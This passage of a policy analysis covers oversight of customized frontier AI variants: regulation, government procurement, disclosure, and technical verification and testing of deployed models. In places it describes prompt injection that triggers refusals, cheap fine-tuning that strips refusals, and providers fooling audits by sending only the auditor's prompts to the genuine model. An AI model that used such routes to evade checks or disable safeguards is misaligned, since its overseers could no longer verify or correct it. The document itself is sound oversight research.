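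More states now regulate frontier AI. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois alongside California and New York as states that have enacted oversight. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, wrote on December 7 that the midterm elections would not end this mix of state laws but could bring a federal standard. A developer planning a variant for 2027 should therefore prepare for the state rules. A federal duty of care, if Congress adopted one, might require more testing than the state rules do.

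### Whether computing power is the right trigger

Regulators like thresholds based on computing power because a company can work out in advance whether it will cross one. The Commission argues that companies need conditions that are simple to check, and that computing power is a single number they can estimate reasonably easily. A test based on behavior would require everyone to agree on which behaviors matter and how much change is too much. Companies would have some reason to object to such a test, because the choice of benchmark or judge can reverse its result.

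A high threshold also avoids creating work that companies and the regulator could not do. The chairs who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties, and even then they thought the AI Office needed many more staff. If every business that fine-tuned a powerful model became a provider, the office might receive thousands of reports from companies with no expertise in biological weapons or cyberattacks.

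A more substantial safety argument for leaving small modifications alone rests on the code's requirement that developers test versions with the fewest safeguards and consider attackers who use fine-tuning to remove refusals. If a developer has shown that an open-weight model is acceptably safe even without its refusals, a bank that accidentally weakens them adds little systemic risk. This argument is good when the model lacks the relevant dangerous capabilities, but much weaker when the safety case depends on the model refusing to use capabilities it has, as it increasingly does for frontier models.

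The main objection to the one-third rule is that the computing power used in training is a poor measure of changes to safeguards. Adding a major new capability often takes a lot of training, so computing power is a tolerable proxy for that, though the Commission calls it "imperfect." Weakening refusals can take almost no training. Changing a system prompt, switching off a filter or moving the model to a customer's network takes none, so a threshold based on training compute cannot capture those changes.

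The Commission's reasoning also depends on the doubtful assumption that providers can foresee the effects of modifications below the threshold. It justifies duties above the threshold partly because the original provider could not reasonably foresee how such large modifications would change the systemic risk. But in the experiments on small models, researchers could not reliably predict the result even when they repeated the same fine-tuning run with a different random seed.

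The guidelines leave some room to correct this. The one-third threshold is only indicative, and the underlying test is whether the modification significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission could decide that a small training run met that test if it stripped the safeguards from a very capable model. But if the Commission did this often, companies would lose the certainty that is the best reason for having a numerical threshold.

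A better rule would probably separate full responsibility for a model from a duty to check it. The high threshold could still determine who becomes a provider, but any company that changed the weights, rules or filters of a systemic-risk model and supplied it to others would have to run a standard set of harmful requests through the parent and the variant, then send the results to the original provider. The rule could also require wider testing whenever a developer intentionally relaxed a refusal, as the Common Criteria treats a change in a product's security claims as major.

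Such a duty would be a small burden for the bank's supplier, but it would be hard to enforce against someone who downloads an open-weight model and shares an altered copy anonymously. A regulator could begin with companies that sell or host modified models, because it can identify these companies and their customers rely on the models.

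## What does a government customer learn about its variant, and what should the public be told?

US rules on buying AI give government customers wide freedom to use a model and some power to test it, but none clearly requires a developer to explain how a variant differs from the model the developer tested. The public has even less claim to an explanation, and people disagree about how much the public should be told.

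### "Any lawful use"

In an AI strategy dated January 9, 2026, the Department of War (2026) told its officials to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. A vendor that accepts this language gives up any restrictions on use beyond those in law. Defense One (2026) took the phrase to mean that AI need only meet the legal standard the Department applies to the use of force in general.

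The deadline passed on July 8, and the Department does not seem to have published a standard clause. Some individual agreements, including OpenAI's, already contain similar wording.

"Lawful" is a looser limit than it sounds. *In Claude We Trust?* (Shany, 2026) cites the Oxford scholar Brianna Rosen's point that neither American nor international law clearly prohibits mass surveillance or autonomous weapons in all circumstances. The government also makes the initial decision about what the law allows. Jessica Tillipman, who directs procurement law studies at George Washington University, writes in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026) that a contractor who disagrees can usually only start a dispute that ends months or years after the contested use.

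The strategy calls for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications." It is unclear whether this concerns only contracts or also how the models behave. On the narrow reading, the fictional ministry's American counterpart would be allowed to ask for anything lawful, but the model would refuse as much as before. Tillipman thinks the wording can reasonably cover filters and refusals too. If she is right, the Department is asking for variants with weaker safeguards.

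The strategy requires little evidence about safety. It orders benchmarks for "model objectivity" and states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." It also makes the ability to deploy a vendor's latest models within 30 days of public release a primary buying criterion. A developer that began work on a variant at the public release would have to build, test and install it in that time. This would leave ample time for automated refusal tests but might not leave enough for experts to try to break new filters, especially if they needed security clearances.

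### What civilian agencies can ask for

The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, drafted a clause in March 2026 called *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*. It would have prohibited a system from refusing to produce output because of a vendor's "discretionary policies" and given the government a license to use the system for any lawful purpose.

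The draft added that vendors would not have to retrain a model or alter its weights. They would presumably have complied by changing system prompts, filters or terms of use, leaving trained refusals as the main protection against misuse. It is unclear whether a trained refusal would have counted as a discretionary policy.

GSA dropped both provisions in June after industry objected, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026). They do not seem to have returned in the final version. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that GSA issued the final version as a class deviation, which works as policy until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking. It took effect on October 19, 2026. GSA planned to add it to its main set of standing contracts on November 6,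 according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, by the law firm Wiley.

The most useful provision for a variant's customer gives the contractor seven days to tell the government about a material change that weakens safety guardrails or behavioral constraints, increases bias, or makes answers less truthful. This duty covers only changes to a service, so the contractor might have nothing to report if a variant's refusals were already weak at delivery.

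A contractor could also be excused from reporting a change it doesn't know about. In the June draft, the seven days for giving notice began when the contractor identified the change. If the final clause works the same way, a contractor that never measures refusals after fine-tuning may never have to give notice. Many contractors sell somebody else's model, and Pullin and colleagues warn that the model's supplier may not know it is supporting a federal contract.

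Agencies can also request documents. In December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance that imposed documentation and disclosure duties on AI vendors and told agencies to revise their purchasing policies, as Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains. GSA's clause follows from that guidance. The guidance implements an executive order against ideological bias in AI, so the documents vendors provide under it are likely to cover neutrality and accuracy more than how a model handles dangerous requests. An earlier budget office memorandum, M-25-21, requires agencies to complete AI impact assessments, and GSA's March draft would have made vendors supply information for those assessments.

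Under that draft, vendors had to provide only "existing commercial documentation," such as system cards. A vendor could have handed over the parent model's public system card, much as the fictional developer did, and the agency would have learned nothing about its variant. The June draft required vendors to disclose whether they had configured a model to comply with rules from outside the federal government, such as foreign regulations. It did not require them to disclose changes made for the agency itself. It also exempted source code, weights and trade secrets.

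The agency's best protection is probably its right to run its own automated tests. The final clause lets the government test for safety, truthfulness, bias and "unsolicited ideological content," and suspend use of a model at any time. An agency could compare how its variant and the general-access model respond to the same harmful requests, and would learn more from this than from most documents.

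The March draft let the government withhold its test questions and methods from vendors, with good reason, since a vendor that knew the questions could train the model on them. But a developer that never sees the results cannot fix the failures they reveal. As a compromise, the June draft required the government to explain enough for a vendor to understand and correct a finding of bias.

Some critics worry about how officials will use the tests. In Will (2026), *‘Hallelujah’*, Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation says she does not know exactly what "unsolicited ideological content" means. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology calls the final clause a better balance than earlier drafts but thinks an official could still use it to pressure a vendor. A vendor that gave in and retrained a model for one agency would create another variant with different rules,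 and the public might never learn why its answers had changed.

### Rules for national security agencies

GSA's clause covers contracts that GSA administers, not the Pentagon's own agreements with AI companies. In June, President Trump gave national security agencies separate instructions in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The agencies must ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system they depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

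This gives the customer a strong right to know about changes after delivery. That right suits Claude Gov, because Anthropic cannot alter it once the Department has it. It is harder to apply to OpenAI's classified deployment, because OpenAI runs and updates its own filters. A material update would seem to need approval, and officials might argue that a filter prevents them from using the system if it blocks a lawful request.

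Trump also ordered agencies to test AI systems and to draw up standard testing methods within 120 days, by late October. White House officials are to review the methods before publication, "where appropriate," and some may be classified. We know of none that the government has published. The order requires methods for checking "conformity" but does not mention comparing a modified model with its parent. Further instructions are to go in a classified annex, so agencies may have stricter duties than the public knows about.

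In June 2026, Trump also issued an executive order that called for a voluntary framework for government testing of leading models before release. The framework probably does not cover a variant that only an agency receives, because that variant is never released publicly, but a developer could still offer it for testing. Tests of the general-access model could also help the agency, mainly in estimating capability ceilings.

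### The case for leaving it to the government

Officials make a constitutional argument and a security argument. The constitutional argument is that an elected government should decide which lawful military actions to take. In his June memorandum, Trump traces public trust to an "unbroken chain of command and accountability" that begins with the democratic process. On this view, a company that forbids a lawful use puts its own judgment above that of the voters' representatives.

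This is a good reason to let the government decide, but a weaker reason for secrecy, because voters cannot hold leaders accountable for choices they do not know about.

The security argument for secrecy is that details help adversaries. An enemy who knew exactly what makes a military variant refuse could plant text that triggers refusals in documents the model will read, and so stop it from working. Someone who stole a copy would benefit from knowing which subjects it discusses freely. These are serious reasons to protect exact rules, system prompts and filter settings, but much weaker reasons to hide that a variant exists or that somebody tested it.

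Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, made a similar distinction in DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*. He said he had never discussed anything sensitive about testing, but "I owe it to people to talk about this." DefenseScoop had asked the Pentagon how it vetted the models of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI before signing contracts in 2025. An official replied with a statement about "risk management practices" and declined to say more.

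### What developers offer instead

Developers tend to point to their contracts, their cleared staff and their own safeguards. OpenAI has published only parts of its agreement. When a member of the public pressed for more, its national security chief, Katrina Mulligan, answered, "I do not agree that I'm obligated to share contract language with you," according to The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings*.

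Anthropic told DefenseScoop in 2025 that it conducts "rigorous safety testing." It also cited an international certificate for managing AI responsibly and good scores on public leaderboards, but neither shows how a lower-refusal variant behaves.

The developers' best argument concerns safeguards they operate themselves. Tillipman thinks these may be the most meaningful protection in OpenAI's agreement, because a filter can stop a forbidden use as it happens, while a contract mostly provides remedies afterward. But she doubts that the protection is secure, and asks which provision would prevail if a filter blocked a use that the "any lawful use" term permits. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that they "do not get to make operational decisions," and said he hoped the government would work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them."

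### The case for telling the public more

Heidy Khlaaf mainly objects that nobody independent has checked the companies' claims. She told DefenseScoop that independent assessment has always been a core requirement for military and safety-critical systems. Based on published evaluations, she thought the four companies' commercial models would probably miss the usual defense thresholds. She also noted that the Pentagon had recently halved the office that oversees operational testing. Her comments date from 2025, so they are better evidence of how the Department began buying these models than of how the current models perform.

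Lawyers have objected to making public policy through private contracts, which Tillipman calls "regulation by contract." A contract binds only the parties who signed it, and they can change it without public debate. In March 2026, after a public backlash, OpenAI revised its terms on domestic surveillance within days of announcing the deal, and Altman announced the new wording on social media. Tillipman argues that Congress and the courts should settle such questions.

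Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department national security lawyer, told The Intercept that OpenAI could clarify the deal only by releasing the contract. The full contract would show what the parties agreed to, including any clause on refusals, but not how the model behaves, because that depends on training and filter settings that the contract may describe only briefly.

People who worry about concentrated power have another reason to want disclosure. Someone trying to seize power illegally normally needs the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse. A model that did their work and obeyed only a few leaders would remove that check, so it would be dangerous even before anyone misused it. Anthropic's constitution forbids Claude to help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control, but that prohibition might not apply to specialized models.

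Officials could reasonably reply that a model loyal to its maker would be just as dangerous. Khlaaf argues that companies have too much control over systems the military relies on, citing an episode in which Grok praised Hitler after xAI changed its system prompt. Joe Carlsmith, who helped write Anthropic's constitution, has acknowledged that a model's refusals are also a form of power. If AI systems did most of an institution's work, they could shut it down by refusing to continue. Disclosure would help with both dangers, because outsiders could look for hidden loyalties to either side.

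Shany argues that safeguards written into a model's constitution would probably protect human rights better than terms that a company and a government negotiate privately, especially since outsiders can hardly monitor national security work. Those safeguards only help if the developer trains the government's variant on the same constitution.

Carlsmith, speaking personally and not for Anthropic, says that a constitution should ideally cover every model whose behavior matters, including helpful-only versions and models a company uses only internally. Readers could then tell which behaviors the company intended and which were mistakes. The constitution could still allow different rules for different models by listing the exceptions for each kind of customer, with the sensitive ones in a confidential annex.

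### Partial disclosure

Most of the dispute is about extremes, such as releasing all of a contract or none of it. Several options fall in between, and they differ in who learns what.

| Option | What it reveals | Who learns it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcing the variant | That it exists, its parent model, the type of customer and the layers changed | Everyone | Says little about its rules or behavior |
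| Publishing the differences between specifications | Which kinds of request have looser rules and which prohibitions remain | Everyone | Describes what the developer intended, which the model may not follow |
| Reporting to a regulator | The full specification, test results and known failures | Specialist civil officials | The regulator may have no authority over defense work |
| Reporting to an inspector general | The same, plus the agency's own records of use | A watchdog inside the government | The watchdog may lack technical staff, and political leaders may be able to remove it |
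| Reporting to a legislative committee | As much as the committee can obtain | Elected members and cleared staff | Members may lack expertise and usually cannot tell the public |

Announcing that a variant exists has the smallest downside of any disclosure. Anthropic and OpenAI have already named products for government customers, apparently without harming anyone's security. A useful announcement would also identify the parent model and the layers that changed, so readers would know which published results might not apply. A government could make an exception when the program's existence is secret.

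The public would learn much more if the fictional developer published the differences between specifications. It could say that the ministry's variant discusses weapons and targeting with authorized users, still refuses to help with chemical or biological weapons, and has unchanged rules on honesty and human oversight. An adversary would learn little from this, since anyone would expect a military model to discuss weapons. The list of unchanged prohibitions may be the most valuable part, and publishing it poses almost no security risk.

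The developer may need the customer's permission to publish even such a list. GSA's March draft, for example, would have made custom models the government's confidential information. The list could also mislead readers if training changed more than the developer intended, as it sometimes did with Claude Gov, so it should come with at least a summary of test results.

Confidential reports can contain a variant's exact rules and its failures, but their value depends on who receives them. Europe's AI Office already gets detailed reports on the most capable civil models, though these probably don't cover military variants because of the exclusion for defense. An inspector general can examine how an agency uses a model on a closed network, which the developer often cannot do. A legislative committee can change the law or withhold money, and it normally includes members of the opposition.

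Independence from the executive matters most when the worry is concentrated power. If an agency grants an exception to keep working with a company that has repeatedly violated the policy, the June memorandum requires it to tell two of the president's assistants but does not require a report to Congress. Reports that stay inside the White House can expose a careless agency, but they offer little protection if the people at the top are misusing the model.

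A reasonable arrangement for the ministry's variant would be to publish an announcement and a broad list of differences, and to give the full specification, test results and incident reports to a legislative committee, with an inspector general providing technical help. The developer would write the specification and report the test results, while the ministry would have to supply the incident reports because it does the monitoring. The committee would still need a way to confirm that the documents describe the model the ministry is running.

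## How could an outsider confirm which model a customer is running?

A legislative committee that receives test results for the ministry's variant needs to know that the testers examined the model the ministry is using. The tested model and the one in use could differ by accident, for example if an engineer installed an older version or compressed the weights after the tests. Someone could also have retrained the model to refuse less and deliberately avoided repeating the tests.

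### Hashes and signed records

The simplest check uses a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. Even two single-character files that differ by one bit have different hashes.

| File contents | As stored | Start of the SHA-256 hash |
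|---|---|---|
| 0 | 00110000 | 5feceb66ffc86f38 |
| 1 | 00110001 | 6b86b273ff34fce1 |

Changing one bit of one weight in a large model changes the hash of its file. A model with 100 billion weights takes up about 200 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and a computer that processes one gigabyte per second can hash it in under four minutes.

A hash identifies a file but contains no information about how the model behaves. Changing the last bit of one weight would probably not noticeably change the model's answers, while retraining could remove its refusals, but either would produce an unrelated hash. Saving the same weights in another format also changes the hash. A mismatch therefore shows only that the testers did not examine this exact file.

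A matching hash can also mislead if it covers only the weights. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for example, would have the same hash. The ministry's developer should also hash the system prompt, the filter settings and the software that runs the model.

The developer can list these hashes beside the hash of the test report and sign the list with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the developer issued the list and that nobody has altered it since. The signature doesn't show that the tests were any good. If the developer also publishes the list in a log that allows additions but no deletions, it can't quietly replace the list later.

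Checking a hash of the model file takes almost no effort and catches most honest mistakes. It is weak against a dishonest operator, who could hash the approved file and run a different one.

### Attestation by hardware

Attestation reduces the need to trust the administrator. Some processors can create a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of the computer that is supposed to prevent the machine's owner from reading or altering its memory. The hardware hashes the software loaded there and signs the hash with a key that is supposed to be impossible to extract. Software inside the sealed area can add the model file's hash to the signed statement.

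*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses sealed areas of hardware to connect a test result to a running model. The developer loads encrypted weights into a sealed area and the auditor loads encrypted test questions, so neither sees the other's material. After the test, the hardware signs a statement linking the hashes of the model and the test to the score, and the statement goes into a public log. When a customer later uses the model, another sealed area checks the model's hash against the log and stops if they don't match. Each answer comes with a signed statement.

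Their prototype ran a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Amazon's cloud. The test cost 2.2 times as much in the sealed area as on the same kind of processor without one. But the prototype could not use graphics processors (GPUs), which normally run language models. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the sealed area and $0.12 on an ordinary GPU, a difference of about 48 times. The prototype processed 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on the GPU.

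The bank could still afford this for a small model. The comparison with the parent model needed about 1,200 harmful prompts per model. If each prompt and its answer totaled 200 tokens, the prototype would need about 36 hours and $14 for each model.

Frontier models are harder to verify because they run on many GPUs at once. Schnabl and colleagues expected GPUs with built-in sealed areas to reduce the overhead to perhaps five times, but said in 2025 that this protection did not extend across several GPUs. Newer hardware may have eased that limit.

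The prototype also had to test a compressed model instead of the full one. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a developer could deploy the full model and rely on a signed record that the compressed copy came from it. That record would not show that the two models behave alike. On a general knowledge test, the compressed model scored 51.4% and the full model 58.9%, though the two setups also differed in other ways. A developer who wants to rely on the audit should deploy the version that was audited.

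Relying on attestation means trusting the company that made the secure hardware. Researchers have also broken into sealed areas, for example by inferring secrets from side effects of the computation or by interfering with how the machine addresses its memory. Some attacks require control of the machine, which the ministry has. Running the audit on hardware from several makers would make a false result harder to produce, but a flaw in any one maker's hardware could leak the weights or the test questions.

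### Identifying a model from its answers

A customer who rents a model through a programming interface usually sees only the text it produces. Asking the model what it is doesn't help much, because a system prompt can make it give another name. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) also found that models could usually name their model family but gave reliable technical details less than 5% of the time. Programs trained to recognize a model's style did no better than chance at distinguishing a model from a compressed copy.

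Model equality testing, a statistical method from 2024, compares many answers at once. The auditor gives the same prompts to a trusted copy of the model and to the one under test, then counts how often pairs of answers have the same token in the same position. The statistic is

(average matches within the trusted copy) + (average matches within the tested model) − 2 × (average matches between the two).

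Suppose two answers from the same source match at 12 positions on average, for both sources. If answers from different sources also match at 12 positions on average, the statistic is 12 + 12 − (2 × 12) = 0. If they match at only 9, it is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. The auditor then shuffles the answers between the two groups many times to see how often chance alone produces a value at least that large.

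The method worked poorly on subtle changes. When Cai and colleagues used it to look for compressed copies of smaller models, in most tests it detected them about 5% of the time, no better than the false-alarm rate they had allowed. It did better on larger models, but became weaker when the provider mixed in answers from the real model. A provider that recognizes the auditor's prompts could also send only those to the real model.

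Honest providers may also complicate the check by changing how randomly a model chooses words or adding a system prompt without telling anyone. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test that allows for such changes. An auditor who has the claimed model's weights calculates how surprising each answer would be if that model had written it. The test adjusts for any shift that affects the whole batch, such as a change in randomness, then counts the answers that are still very surprising. It raises an alarm if there are more of these than honest settings would normally produce.

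One audit takes 200 requests and a few minutes on one GPU, and costs less than $0.16 in fees. Across 26 apparently honest services, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. The table shows how often the test detected a provider that claimed to run Qwen3.8-27B but secretly used another model for a tenth of its answers.

| Model used for a tenth of the answers | Detected from short answers | Detected from longer answers |
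|---|---|---|
| Previous release, from an outside provider | 33% | 69% |
| Previous release, from the developer's own platform | 42% | 0% |
| Sibling model with a different design | 73% | 100% |
| Smaller sibling model | 83% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another company | 100% | 100% |

In TokenRhythm's experiments, model equality testing detected none of the substitutions once its threshold allowed for the same honest settings. TokenRhythm used its own adaptation of the test, so the test's original designers might get better results.

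The previous release is the closest case in these experiments to a customer's variant, and it was the hardest to detect. Even when the copy from the developer's platform wrote a quarter of the longer answers, the test detected it only 7% of the time. A lightly fine-tuned model is probably more like its parent than one release is like the next. If it answered every request, some of its effect might also look like a shift in the whole batch, which the test is designed to ignore. We know of no published detection rate for this case.

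The auditor could improve the odds of telling the two models apart by choosing prompts on which they should differ, such as requests that only one of them refuses. This is partly a test of behavior, and it would miss changes the auditor hadn't thought of.

These tests also require a trusted copy of the model, or at least a trusted source of its answers. Anyone can get that for an open-weight model, but for Claude Gov an auditor would need help from Anthropic or whoever hosts it.

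### Showing descent from a parent model

A bank that hires a contractor to fine-tune a model may want to know whether the contractor started from the parent model it promised. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test that works because fine-tuning usually leaves much of a model's behavior intact. The tester measures how often the new model's answers match the promised parent's, then compares this with the match rates of unrelated models. An unusually high rate is evidence that the new model came from that parent, but an ordinary rate is inconclusive because heavy retraining could have hidden the connection.

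*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) uses another trace, the improvement in a model's ability to predict its training data after fine-tuning. Models made from the fine-tuned model should inherit some of that improvement. The paper suggests using this to check a contractor's first delivery and later updates.

Developers can also plant a fingerprint by training a model to give an unusual reply to a secret prompt. Using a different fingerprint for each customer could help trace a leaked copy, though further training might erase the fingerprint. A defense ministry may object because a fingerprint is a hidden trigger, even if it is harmless.

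Knowing which model a variant descends from helps support some safety claims. If the ministry's variant comes from the stated parent, the parent's capability ceiling may apply to it too. Attacks that work on a parent tend to work better on its descendants than attacks developed on unrelated models, so testers would know which attacks to try first. But the approved variant and a copy with its refusals removed have the same parent, so a lineage test could pass both.

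### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof can show that someone carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers in it. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short string that fixes the model's weights without disclosing them. The operator then supplies each answer with a proof that it came from those weights. The checker doesn't have to trust the operator or the hardware maker, but an auditor still has to confirm that the committed weights are the weights it tested.

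The obstacle to proving which model ran is computing time. In 2024, a system called zkLLM needed up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion weights. That is the largest model we know of for which this has been done, and frontier models are probably much larger. *NanoZK* (2026) divides the work by proving each layer of the model separately.

Proofs of training would be even more useful for variants, because they could show that a developer made a model from a particular parent and dataset. They are also harder to produce. A 2024 system called Kaizen took about 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image model with 10 million weights. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) extends the approach to language models. Even a complete proof of training would not show that the data was harmless.

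| Method | What a pass shows | Cost | Whom the checker must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash and signed record | This file is the one on the record | Minutes | Whoever computes the hash and runs the machine |
| Attestation | This machine loaded the recorded model | About 48 times GPU cost in a 2025 prototype | The hardware maker |
| Test of answers | The answers are consistent with the claimed model | Under $0.16 in fees for 200 requests, plus GPU time | Whoever supplies the trusted copy |
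| Lineage test | The model probably descends from the stated parent | Varies | Whoever supplies the parent and comparison models |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The committed weights produced this answer | Up to 15 minutes per run at 13 billion weights | Whoever links the commitment to the tested model |

### On an isolated classified network

As Anthropic told the courts, it cannot see or change Claude after deployment, and this protects the Pentagon from its supplier. The government's argument changed once it became clear that Anthropic lacked this access. On March 17, Under Secretary of War Emil Michael warned that Anthropic might alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, his declaration a week later discussed only the risk from model updates, and the government's lawyers then argued that Anthropic might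 deliver a "poisoned" new version.

Michael had also warned that Claude might "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data. Hashes help much more with detecting changes to a model than with detecting poisoning. If the deployed file still has the hash recorded at delivery, its weights have not changed. But a poisoned version would also have a valid hash and signature, so the Pentagon would have to find the problem by testing each new version before approving it.

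Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas, at the appeal hearing in May, said that leaving aside the idea of a remote "kill switch", the Pentagon would still be concerned that the model was unpredictable. Confirming which model is running does not make it more predictable.

Because of the same isolation, the developer cannot confirm what its customer is running. Someone with access to the weights could fine-tune them, and someone who only administers the system might change its instructions or keep using a version the developer had withdrawn. Nothing in the court's account suggests that the Pentagon did any of this with Claude Gov. But if a serious failure became public, Anthropic could vouch only for the model it delivered, and could not establish from its own records whether that model or an altered copy had caused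 the failure.

The fictional ministry could give its developer and the committee better evidence without connecting its network to the outside. The developer would deliver the variant with a signed list of hashes. The ministry's evaluators would check their copy against the list before testing it. A technician from the inspector general's office would check the deployed copy against the same list at unannounced times. The technician should not work for the people who run the system.

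Attestation would make these checks harder to fake. The technician could bring in a random number chosen by the committee and have the server include it in its signed statement, so that nobody could reuse an old statement. The statement would contain hashes and a signature but no prompts or answers, which might make it easier to clear for release. The developer could check it with the hardware maker's public key and confirm that the approved variant was running, without learning how the ministry was using it.

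However, attestation covers only the servers the technician examines. The ministry could run the approved variant on those and an altered copy on a machine it hasn't disclosed. To rule that out, inspectors would need a full list of the computers that could run the model and permission to examine any of them, which few armed forces would give an outsider.

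## How could an outsider test whether a variant follows its stated rules?

Suppose a hash check confirms that the fictional ministry is running the variant its developer delivered. An evaluator asks the model how much explosive would bring down a certain kind of bridge, and it answers in full. That would be a failure in the general-access model, but it may be exactly what the ministry wanted from its variant. The evaluator needs the variant's own behavioral specification to tell whether the answer is a failure.

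An evaluator who relied on the public specification would also miss violations of any rule that exists only in the ministry's version.

### Testing a model rule by rule

An evaluator who has the right specification can write tests for each rule. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) automated this for rules published by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. One model invented situations that would test a rule and turned them into prompts. For OpenAI's rule that a model should be rationally optimistic, one situation was a student who had failed an exam and wanted encouragement. The researchers kept 20 prompts per rule, 2,360 in total. The model under test answered each prompt, and a judge model, given the rule and examples of good and bad answers, decided whether the answer complied.

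Ahmed and colleagues proposed that, at a minimum, a company's models should satisfy the company's own rules when its own model is the judge. By this measure, Anthropic's models complied 81.6% of the time, OpenAI's 75.9% and Google's 64%. Those models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to current ones. They also don't estimate how often the models broke rules in ordinary use, because the researchers picked prompts that would draw out both good and bad answers.

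Twenty prompts per rule are enough to find rules that a model often breaks, but too few to show that it reliably follows a rule. A model that passes all twenty could still fail about 14% of similar prompts.

Judges from three companies gave similar overall scores, so the companies' own judges do not seem to have been especially lenient. But this agreement does not show that the scores were correct. One OpenAI rule requires the model to try to prevent imminent harm but also give only generic advice with a disclaimer. When models explained how to perform CPR in an emergency, the judges marked the answers as noncompliant. Ahmed and colleagues blame the wording of the rule, which the judges applied too literally.

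If a ministry's rules tell the model to support "authorized operations" but never define the term, two graders may mark the same answer differently. People who know the work should grade a sample of answers before anyone trusts an automated judge with the rest.

### Rules that contradict each other

Some failures are caused by contradictions in the specification itself. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) examined the text of OpenAI's Model Spec without testing whether any model follows it. In one contradiction it reports, a user asks the model to add explanatory comments to code that contains a syntax error, and to return only the code. One rule forbids changes the user didn't ask for and another requires code that runs, so no answer can satisfy both.

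The researchers split the document into 405 rules. Checking every pair would have meant more than 80,000 comparisons, so they grouped related rules and asked a language model to look for conflicts within each group. For each conflict, the model had to describe a concrete situation in which both rules applied and show that nothing else in the document resolved the conflict. The model reported 13 conflicts, and the researchers confirmed five, at $11.12 per confirmed conflict. OpenAI's developers responded positively and began discussing the conflicts internally.

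Behavioral tests can miss contradictions in the stated rules, because every model tested may happen to resolve a contradiction the same way. If the models do behave differently, the difference may come from their training rather than the rules.

Xie and colleagues compared only rules with equal authority, because the Model Spec already ranks its rules and the higher one prevails in a conflict. An amended specification needs the same ranking. If the ministry's developer adds permission to discuss targeting but does not state whether it overrides the general rules about physical harm, the variant could break a rule whether it refuses or complies. Checking the specification for such gaps before testing would take little effort and would keep evaluators from arguing over cases where no model could follow every rule.

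### Levels of access

How much an evaluator can conclude depends on what the developer lets them see. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose three access levels in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* and match them to the European code's standards for "appropriate" access. They intended the levels for tests of dangerous capabilities, but the levels also suit tests of rule-following. The last column of the table applies them to a variant.

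| Level | What the evaluator gets | What the evaluator could conclude about a variant |
|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Answers and written reasoning, a helpful-only version, filters that can be switched off, the specification and system prompt | How often it breaks rules on the prompts tried, and whether its training or its filters produce the refusals |
| AL2, grey-box | Also the probability of each word, the filters' responses, and permission to fine-tune | How likely rarer failures are, and whether a little retraining brings out hidden behavior |
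| AL3, white-box | Also full access to activations and filters, details of the training data, and complete internal test reports | Whether the internals or the data point to behavior that no prompt has yet triggered |

Word probabilities can reveal rare failures that repeated sampling is slow to find. If a variant has a 3% chance of complying with a particular forbidden request, an evaluator who asks 20 times has a 54% chance (0.97²⁰) of never seeing it comply. If the first word largely determines whether the model refuses, the evaluator can estimate the 3% from the probabilities for that word in a single run.

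Charnock and colleagues suggest that AL1 might suit minor updates, but a developer could describe almost any variant as minor. AL2 seems a more sensible minimum when a developer has changed both the weights and the rules, and Charnock and colleagues think frontier companies could provide it today. They knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model.

Deep access is of little use if evaluators don't have enough time. Under the European code, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and the British government's AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic fine-tuned that model to make a version of Claude Gov.

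The fictional ministry has the weights on its own network, which is an unusual advantage. If the contract allows it, its evaluators could examine activations without asking the developer for a special interface. They would still need the developer to provide the training data.

### Comparing the variant with its parent

An evaluator can give the parent and the variant the same prompts, then use the amended specification to tell which differences in their responses the developer intended. Even if the specification is vague, any large difference on a subject unrelated to the amendments, such as fraud, needs an explanation.

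Model diffing compares a model's internal activations before and after fine-tuning. The evaluator feeds the same text to both versions and looks for activation patterns that fine-tuning added, removed or strengthened. OpenAI found its "misaligned persona" pattern with this kind of comparison.

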